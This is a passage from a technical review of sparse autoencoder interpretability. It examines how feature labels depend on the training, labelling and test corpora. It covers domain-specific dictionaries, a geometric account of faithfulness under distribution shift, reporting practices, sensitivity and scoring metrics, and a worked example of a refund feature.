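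The second SAE adds only about five active features per token, and three such SAEs can run together with little loss. However, one trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

The Russian result also bears on the gaps that Karne found between languages. Without any change to the model, adding 1,024 features raised explained variance from 45.5% to 72.5% for Russian and from 34.8% to 69.5% for Japanese. So an SAE can handle a language badly even when the model has learned it well. Karne used SAEs trained on a broader corpus, though, so the dictionary may explain less of the gap for Serbian.

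Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues found that labels for the chemistry features had an average detection score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for features from the general SAE. They tested the chemistry features on chemistry text and the general ones on web pages, so the chemistry labels may have scored higher because chemistry text is easier to describe.

### Rare concepts and the choice of examples

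A researcher may have only a few pages about a rare concept, which is too little to train an SAE. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used 9,200 tokens from physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from OpenWebText, then fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on the retrieved text. This SAE's features covered more of the rare words in physics papers than the features of an SAE fine-tuned on all of OpenWebText.

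They also trained on the original sample several times over. This improved results on other physics papers but worsened them on physics questions and instructions. The SAE had probably learned the format of the papers along with the physics, and testing only on papers would not have revealed this.

A different training objective can also help with rare concepts, which count for little in an average error. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average with

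(1/t) × ln(average of e^(tL))

where L is the error on one example and t controls how much large errors count. If two examples have errors of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2. The new objective gives 2.4 when t is 1 and 2.9 when t is 10, so the larger error dominates. Labels for SAEs trained this way were better at predicting activations on physics papers. Fine-tuning with the ordinary average improved reconstruction but not the labels.

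In a more practical test, the researchers used a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. It had learned only from male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. Its accuracy was 24.4% for the group it handled worst. Removing gender-related features raised this to 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on similar biographies. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised the figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, so fine-tuning the SAEs helped substantially only without retraining.

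### Medical dictionaries and medical labels

O'Neill and colleagues argue that researchers should generally train SAEs on text from one field instead of building ever larger general ones. They trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance. Their features included infectious mononucleosis and loss of taste, while the Gemma Scope features listed for comparison included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

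The corpus covers a narrow range of medical text, since about 94% of the examples come from one collection of entrance exam questions. Hospital notes have a different vocabulary and format, so the advantage over Gemma Scope might be smaller on them. The medical SAEs would probably do much worse on general text, as the fully fine-tuned SAEs did.

O'Neill and colleagues list a feature labelled "Lapse feature" as clinically relevant. Its two examples are about a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. The feature could represent prolapse, or respond to the letters "lapse" in any word, including "relapse" and "collapse". The prolapse explanation looks more natural in a corpus of medical questions than it would in a newspaper.

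Labels can also fail to transfer within medicine. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an SAE on the output of a search model that turns each query or passage into one vector. They wrote labels for the SAE's features using one collection of clinical literature, then had a language model use the same labels to predict which features would be active on texts from five other collections. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual feature activity.

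| Test corpus | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CURE (used for the labels) | Biomedical literature | 0.44 |
| MIRIAD | Medical articles | 0.33 |
| Bioinformatics | Online questions and web pages | 0.29 |
| Medical sciences | Online questions and web pages | 0.29 |
| NFCorpus | Nutrition questions and research papers | 0.26 |
| Biology | Online questions and web pages | 0.23 |

The labels kept between half and three quarters of their predictive power. Similarity of genre only partly explains how much they kept. NFCorpus consists mostly of research papers, like the original collection, yet the labels did worse there than on two of the collections based on online questions.

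The correlation was modest even on the original corpus, possibly because the language model making the predictions had only 4 billion parameters. Five medical experts reached 0.81 on 30 passages, but only for features chosen from the 60 with the best scores. Writing new labels from each of the other collections could show whether the problem lay in the labels or the features. If the new labels scored 0.44 on the collection they were written from, the features would be fine and the old labels too narrow.

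The label "pandemic impact" was probably too narrow for one feature. The feature was active on a question about how kidney stones affect quality of life and on a passage that answered it, though neither mentions a pandemic. Much recent medical literature is about the impact of COVID-19, so a feature for the impact of any health problem could easily get this label.

### Detail and fragmentation

A dictionary trained on a narrow corpus has more room for the field's own concepts, but the extra room can cause feature splitting, in which one concept splits into several narrower features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. In a related problem, absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a narrower feature covers. For example,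 a feature for female names might respond to every female name except "Lily" because "Lily" has its own feature.

According to *Tree SAE* (2026), larger dictionaries split concepts more. Restricting a dictionary to one field probably has a similar effect, because it leaves more entries for each concept. O'Neill and colleagues instead expect narrow training to reduce splitting and absorption, but better reconstruction and higher label scores don't directly measure either.

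An SAE can also combine concepts that happen to occur together. Suppose every patient with a broken hip in a set of exam questions is elderly. A dictionary with separate features for old age and broken hips needs two active features to represent such a patient. If it has a single feature for elderly patients with broken hips, it needs only one and can reconstruct the activation equally well, so training for sparsity favors the combined feature. The feature's label would be correct for every exam question, but the feature would be a poor fit for sports reports, where young people break their hips too.

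How much this matters depends on the purpose. The combined feature may be good enough for someone who will only study exam questions, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model represents old age.

### A geometric explanation

Even an SAE with a suitable set of concepts may reconstruct new text badly if the activations there point in different directions. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, describe this problem using the second-moment matrix

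M = E[xxᵀ]

xxᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of coordinates in an activation x, and E is the average over a body of text. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the average squared length of the activations along it. The r directions with the largest eigenvalues, λ₁ to λᵣ, span the active subspace, where the activations mostly lie.

Let Π_old and Π_new be the projections onto the active subspaces for the SAE's training text and the new text. A projection keeps the part of an activation that lies in a subspace and discards the rest. Π_D is the same kind of projection for the dictionary, onto the r directions that best summarize its entries. The faithfulness gap is

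Δ(Π_D) = ‖Π_new − Π_D‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is zero if the dictionary's main directions span the same subspace as those of the new text.

Lim, Kim and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits how large the gap can be for a dictionary that matches its training text perfectly:

Δ(Π_old) ≤ (2/γ_old) × ‖M_new − M_old‖

Here γ_old is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_old. The gap grows at most in proportion to the change in the second-moment matrix, and the constant of proportionality can be larger if the old active directions did not stand out clearly from the rest.

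The second bound concerns the loss L(Π) = E‖x − Πx‖², the average squared length that a projection discards on the new text:

(γ_new/2) × Δ² ≤ L(Π_D) − L(Π_new) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) × Δ²

Here γ_new is the same difference for M_new, and λ₁ and λ_d are M_new's largest and smallest eigenvalues. The extra loss from using the dictionary's subspace instead of the best one therefore lies between two multiples of the squared gap.

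### Rotating two coordinates

Suppose a layer has two coordinates and we keep one direction, so r = 1. On the old text, the average squared length is 9 along (1, 0) and 1 along (0, 1). On the new text, the same pattern is rotated by 30 degrees, so most of the squared length lies along (0.87, 0.5).

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| M_old | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| M_new | 7, 3.46 | 3.46, 3 |
| Difference | −2, 3.46 | 3.46, 2 |

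The size of the difference is √(4 + 12 + 12 + 4), or about 5.66. Since γ_old is 9 − 1 = 8, the first bound limits the gap to (2/8) × 5.66 = 1.41. For a single direction, the gap is √2 times the sine of the angle, so the actual gap here is 0.71, half the bound.

The old direction discards the second coordinate, whose average square on the new text is 3. The best direction discards only 1, so the extra loss is 2. In two dimensions, both sides of the second bound equal this value, (8/2) × 0.5 = 2.

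| Rotation | Faithfulness gap | Squared length discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 of 10 |
| 30° | 0.71 | 3 of 10 |
| 60° | 1.22 | 7 of 10 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 9 of 10 |

A large change in M doesn't always produce a gap. If the new text only doubled the length of every activation, M would quadruple, but the active direction would stay the same.

The main limitation of this account is that a real SAE isn't a projection. It usually has many more entries than the layer has dimensions, so it can use directions outside its main subspace. A small average loss also doesn't guarantee that an SAE reconstructs rare concepts well, as the Pile dictionary's poor reconstruction of refusal showed.

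### Adapting the dictionary in two steps

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) corrects the dictionary using only about 2,000 activations from the new text, without retraining the SAE or changing its encoder.

1. GAE finds the active subspace of the new activations and rotates the dictionary's main subspace onto it. Many rotations would do this, so it picks the one that moves the dictionary entries least.
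2. It then refits the entries by regression, so that the existing feature activations reconstruct the new activations as well as possible. Penalties discourage entries from leaving the new subspace or moving far from their rotated positions.

In the two-coordinate example, take an activation of length 3 along the new direction, (2.6, 1.5). The old encoder reads only the first coordinate, so the feature's activation is 2.6. The original dictionary gives (2.6, 0). After the rotation, the reconstruction is 2.6 × (0.87, 0.5) = (2.25, 1.3), which has the right direction but is too short. The second step can fix this by lengthening the entry. (GAE finally blends the results of the two steps, with a weight chosen on separate activations.)

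Lim, Kim and colleagues tested GAE on GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1.4B with recent web text, company financial filings, and prompts designed to cause hallucinations. Their main measure of faithfulness is how far the model's score for its output falls, on a normalized scale, when they remove the 32 most important features. A larger drop means that the features the SAE identifies as important do matter. The table gives the results for SAEs. The alternatives include fine-tuning, retraining on the new text, adding a second SAE, and training on the model's own output.

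| Model | New text | Original SAE | Best alternative | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Recent web text | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Small | Financial filings | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Small | Hallucination prompts | 1.13 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Recent web text | 1.54 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Financial filings | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Hallucination prompts | 1.43 | 1.88 | 1.89 |

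GAE clearly improves on the original SAE, but its lead over the best alternative is mostly tiny. Its advantage in speed is much larger. It took less than 3 seconds per model, while retraining took between 39 minutes and 4 hours. GAE also came first in all six settings for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The largest transcoder gain was for Pythia on financial filings, from 0.83 to 1.65. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a public SAE and hallucination prompts, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

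Testing the steps separately complicates the geometric explanation. For the GPT-2 transcoder on hallucination prompts, the rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the faithfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. Both steps together left a gap of 1.59 and raised the score to 0.96. So the rotation helps as a starting point for the refit, but a smaller gap alone doesn't make the explanations better.

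GAE may also work poorly for rare concepts. The rotation drops whatever the dictionary contains outside its r main directions, and a rare concept contributes little to those. If a concept occurs on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 2,048 activations has about an 81% chance of missing it.

### The same activations with a different meaning

After GAE, every input activates the same features as strongly as before. Lim, Kim and colleagues caution that the features may not have the same meaning or effect on the model, because both also depend on the dictionary directions, which have changed.

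Their own example shows how large the change can be. For a prompt that should continue with "American", they measured how much the three most important features favored nationality words over unrelated words. The features and their activations were the same with both dictionaries, but the total was −0.55 with the original dictionary, meaning that the features worked against nationality words, and +1.39 with the adapted one.

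Rereading a feature's top examples can't detect such a change. The encoder is the same, so the top examples from any given corpus are too, and a label based on them would not change. To recheck a label after adaptation, a researcher has to examine how the feature's new direction affects the model's output, for example by repeating any steering tests. The researcher also has to check the old label against examples from the new text, since GAE doesn't correct a label that was already too narrow.

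## Reporting and controlling the choice of corpus

To recheck a label, a researcher needs to know which text it came from. Papers and feature directories often omit some of this information, although most of it would fit in a short table.

### What to report

A full report names all four datasets: the model's training data, the dictionary training corpus, the labelling corpus and the test corpus. If the developer hasn't disclosed the model's training data, "unknown" is an acceptable entry. For each corpus the researchers chose, readers also need the number of tokens, the sampling method, any filtering, and the mix of languages and formats such as prose, code and chat. They also need any chat template, because features can respond to the template itself. In the Qwen1.5 study of refusal, the Pile SAE's top-ranked feature was most active on markers of the chat format.

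The report should also state which part of the activation range the examples came from and what activation threshold the researchers used when they tested the label. If they wrote the label from the ten strongest examples, a user who treats any activation above zero as a match is relying on the label far outside the range it came from.

Reporting the number of training tokens matters because readers can't infer it from quality scores. On Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues measured an automated interpretability score of 0.852 for an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and 0.866 for one trained on 500 million.

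Vague descriptions of filtering also cause trouble. *Qwen-Scope* removed extremely large activations before training but didn't specify a threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore evaluated those SAEs with guessed cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) is a much better example of how to report a corpus. Its released code specifies the exact version of every dataset, tokenizer, model and SAE. The paper also reports the effect of its one length filter, which skipped documents under 16 characters. The filter removed 83 of the 144,467 documents used for training and held-out data, or 335 tokens, so readers can safely ignore it.

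*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) describes a labelling corpus in similar detail. The corpus has 78,749 tokens, written from templates in 13 formats that include Python, web addresses, e-mail headers and short passages in Japanese. The paper acknowledges that templates don't reproduce how often things occur in natural text.

### What Neuronpedia shows

Neuronpedia lists the dataset that each feature's examples come from, which many papers don't do. The table covers one feature from each of five sets of SAEs. Token counts are the number of prompts multiplied by the length of each prompt.

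| Model | Source of examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | FineWeb | 3.1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | The Pile | 4.7 million |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | The Pile | 3.1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | The Pile | 3.1 million |
| Gemma 3 27B, chat version | Two collections of chats | 122 million |

Comparing labels across these models therefore also means comparing corpora. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, released for comparison with those for the base model. But the examples on Neuronpedia for the chat model's SAEs come from the Pile, so the examples may not show what the features do in conversations.

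The examples for Gemma 3 27B come from chats, apparently in the same two collections from which McDougall and colleagues took the prompts for training the chat SAEs. Reusing those collections is a sensible way to find examples, but it doesn't test the labels independently.

Readers of the pages can also mistake one corpus for another. In the SAE settings for Gemma 2 2B, the "Dataset" field lists the Pile, although Google trained that SAE on its own pretraining data. The field probably refers to the text used for the examples. Neuronpedia has no SAE settings for the Gemma 3 feature.

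One feature of Gemma 2 2B has three labels: "em-dashes and various forms of long dashes or hyphens", "Text before and after double dashes" and "--Fe conditions". Three language models wrote them, apparently from the same corpus. The tokens that the feature promotes most are nearly all long dashes, so the first two labels are plausible and the third is probably a poor label. If each label had come from a different corpus, readers could easily have blamed the corpora for the disagreement.

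### Controls and what they can detect

No single control covers every way a label can depend on its corpus.

| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Label the unit again from a second, very different corpus | The first label covers only part of what the unit responds to |
| Test the label on a kind of text kept out of the labelling corpus | The label depends on the original subjects or style |
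| Repeat the procedure with random directions | Almost any direction would have produced a readable label |
| Show readers randomly chosen text | Readers find patterns that aren't there |
| Take examples from the whole activation range | The label fits only the strongest activations |
| Compare inputs that differ in form but not in meaning | The unit depends on a language, script, format or particular word |
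| Write several descriptions of the unit | The unit has several meanings, or the evidence doesn't favor one label |

The second corpus should contain a different kind of text from the first, because two collections of web pages may share the same gaps. For OpenAI's persona features, web pages and chats produced clearly different examples. The extra labelling is cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost about $1,300, less than a tenth of a cent per feature.

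The two random controls are for detecting different problems. In the BERT study, comparison with random sentences showed that annotators weren't imagining most of the patterns, but comparison with random directions showed that even a real pattern was poor evidence about a neuron.

Serbian text written in both of its alphabets is a nearly ideal way to compare inputs that differ only in form. Researchers usually have to settle for less exact matches, such as translations, paraphrases, or the same request written as a web page and as a chat message, and they should have people check that the meaning is the same.

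Comparisons between corpora need a separate control for chance, such as a bootstrap for labels or several seeds for dictionaries. Benchmarks also need to be run more than once. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that SAEBench scores vary more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers assume, so a small difference between SAEs trained on two corpora may be noise.

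Several descriptions of a feature are useful only if they come from different evidence. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three language models label each of 16,384 features and treated agreement between the labels as a sign of reliability. Their system helps people sort failures by cause, such as labels that miss a shared spelling pattern and features with no coherent pattern. They acknowledge that the models may share biases. The models also see the same examples, so their agreement can't reveal that the examples are one-sided. For example, three models shown only the Quora questions for BERT's neuron 221 would probably all say that it responds to songs.

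Labeling each part of the activation range separately is one way to get different evidence. Feldhus and Kopf note that a unit may represent different concepts at different activation levels and recommend methods that can capture this.

### Measuring feature sensitivity

Activating examples show when a feature is active, but not when it fails to activate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures with newly written text:

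1. For each feature, they collected 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of OpenWebText or the Pile. Ten were the strongest, and the other five were a sample weighted toward stronger activations. Each example included the ten tokens on either side of the active one.
2. GPT-4.1-mini read the examples and wrote ten new texts with the same kind of content.
3. They ran the new texts through the model and recorded the share that activated the feature. This share is the feature's sensitivity, so a feature active on seven of the ten texts scores 0.7.

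GPT-4.1-mini was not given a label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score. In early trials, including an automatic label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because some labels were too general or imprecise.

Most features had high sensitivity, but some with excellent labels did not. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of one feature's sensitivity, but chance can't explain this many low scores. If every feature had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two of the 1,347 would score 0.5 or less.

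Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Absorption may be one reason, since a wider dictionary has more narrow features.

Two things complicate the comparison. Tian and colleagues left out features that were too rare or that stopped activating when the examples were shortened, which excluded 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The wider SAEs were also trained on more data, 16 billion tokens rather than 8 billion, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). But sensitivity also fell with width in seven other SAE designs, all much smaller, so the trend is probably real.

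The main risk is that the generator misses the true pattern. To check for this, the researchers showed human raters 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, mixed with real activating examples and unrelated texts. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating examples.

This rules out careless writing by GPT-4.1-mini, but people can miss a pattern too. The GPT-2 XL neuron labelled "days of the week" seemed to respond only when the word "on" came before the day. A generator might write "Thursday is usually quiet", and a rater might accept it. The low score would then make the neuron look unreliable when it was responding to a more specific pattern. Small edits to the failed texts, such as adding "on", could help distinguish a specific neuron from an unreliable one.

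High sensitivity doesn't show that a label transfers to other corpora, because the generated texts imitate examples from a single corpus. Asking the generator to express the same content as a chat message, in code or in another language would test transfer.

### Choosing a score and the test data

Sensitivity also does not measure whether a label covers everything the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to all pets, but its 15 examples happen to mention only dogs. If it is active on every new text about dogs, its sensitivity is 1, and the test does not show that it also responds to cats.

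*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines this kind of weakness in 18 scores, including those used in earlier studies and some standard statistical measures that nobody had tried for this purpose. It describes each evaluation as a comparison between a list of the unit's activations on every input in a dataset and a list of which inputs fit the label. It illustrates the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on pets. Precision and recall have the same meaning as in the GPT-2 XL study.

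| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Precision alone can't distinguish "dog" from "pet", and recall alone can't distinguish "animal" from "pet".

The researchers turned this into two tests. They took a correct label and either removed a random half of the inputs that fit it or added an equal number of randomly chosen wrong ones. A useful score should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve.

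AUROC failed, mainly because of rarely active units. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, and a label fits those 10 plus 10 others. Half the inputs the label fits are wrong, so its F1 is 0.67 and its IoU is 0.5. But its AUROC is 0.9995, because the 10 errors are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive inputs. This matters a great deal for SAE features, which are rarely active.

Correlation also failed when half of the inputs were top examples and half were random, as in OpenAI's 2023 method. In a separate test on units with known functions, the researchers measured how well each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. Ordinary correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on mixed top and random inputs got 0.66.

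Oikarinen and colleagues also say that the test data must not overlap with the data used to write the label. This prevents overfitting but isn't enough to detect dependence on a corpus. If we remove the cat from the six images, "dog" and "pet" both get a perfect score on all three measures. Adding any number of new images without cats wouldn't change this, so a better score can't make up for a gap in the test data.

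They also warn against relying on generated inputs alone, because researchers know that the generated texts fit the label but usually don't know which other texts fit it too. A sounder approach is to measure precision on generated text and recall on existing text, as Huang and colleagues did. For the pet feature, searching a broad corpus for activating text would find the texts about cats.

### Inputs built to activate a unit

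Researchers can avoid choosing a corpus by constructing an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) did this for 924 BERT neurons in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. For each neuron, they started with random numbers in place of a word and made 5,000 small changes, each calculated to raise the neuron's activation the most.

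The resulting inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron, out of BERT's whole vocabulary, averaged only 1.3. But the inputs did not resemble real words. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.12, about the same as the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For one neuron in the first layer, the closest words were "triple", "slightest" and "serie".

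Baeumel and colleagues argue that a word can't represent what a neuron encodes if it produces only 3% of the neuron's maximum possible activation. This seems too strong, because BERT never receives the inputs that produce the maximum in practice, and a neuron's response to them may have little to do with its role in processing text. Baeumel and colleagues also compared these inputs with single words, and full sentences might have activated the neurons more strongly.

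Inputs of this kind remove the dependence on a corpus, but they are unlike anything in any corpus. A better compromise is to have a language model write readable text that activates the unit, as the agents in the 2026 study of Qwen neurons did. The text still reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it, so it works best alongside a real corpus.

### Two objections

Testing a label on a few corpora provides definite information, even though no set of corpora is complete and the label could fail on the next one. If a feature is active on all 100 texts of some kind that fit its label, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such texts, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. There is no such limit for kinds of text that nobody has tested. A report that lists the tested kinds lets readers see whether the limit applies to the texts they are interested in.

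The other objection is that a label only has to hold where someone uses it. An engineer who monitors English customer-service chats doesn't need a label to hold for Serbian novels. I think this is right, but the engineer still needs to test the label on those chats. The objection also doesn't cover public labels, whose authors can't know how others will use them. The *Secret Hitler* study, for example, used existing labels to look for deception in a game.

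### A worked example

In this invented example, researchers are labelling an SAE feature in a chat model. Its ten strongest examples from web pages are about returning goods to shops, so they first label it "store refund policies". In chats, the strongest examples are from customers asking for their money back. Weaker examples from both corpora include cancelled flights and concerts. The researchers change the label to "getting money back for a purchase".

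They then test the new label on 100 texts of each kind that fit it and on 100 near misses, such as messages about a purchase with no refund. The German messages are translations of the English ones.

| Test text | Active when the label fits | Active on near misses |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 91 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| English chat messages | 86 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| The same messages in German | 43 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
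| Code for handling payments | 6 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The broader label works well on English web pages and chats. The feature misses more than half of the German messages, and a difference in subject can't explain this because the messages are translations. In code, the feature doesn't distinguish refunds from other payments.

The researchers also test the feature on 5,000 random English chat messages that aren't about refunds, and it is active on 10 of them, or 0.2%. If one message in 100 is about a refund, a monitor based on the feature would correctly flag 86 out of every 10,000 messages and wrongly flag about 20, so about 81% of its flags would be right. At the 5% rate from the near misses, only 15% of its flags would be right, so the report has to state which kind of non-refund text the researchers used.

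As a last control, they repeat the procedure with 20 random directions. Sixteen get a readable label, but texts that fit the label never score clearly higher than near misses.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model training data | Unknown |
| Dictionary training corpus | 1 billion tokens of English web pages, without documents under 50 tokens |
| Labelling corpora | 5 million tokens each of English web pages and English chats, sampled at random, with the chats in the model's own template |
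| Examples used | From each corpus, the 10 strongest and 10 from the rest of the activation range |
| Test corpora | 200 new texts of each kind in the table above, plus 5,000 random chat messages |
| Counted as active | Any activation above zero, on any token |
| Label | Getting money back for a purchase, in English web pages and chats; misses over half of German messages; uninformative in code |

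The SAE's training text was all English, so the part of the label about German describes the feature and not necessarily the model.
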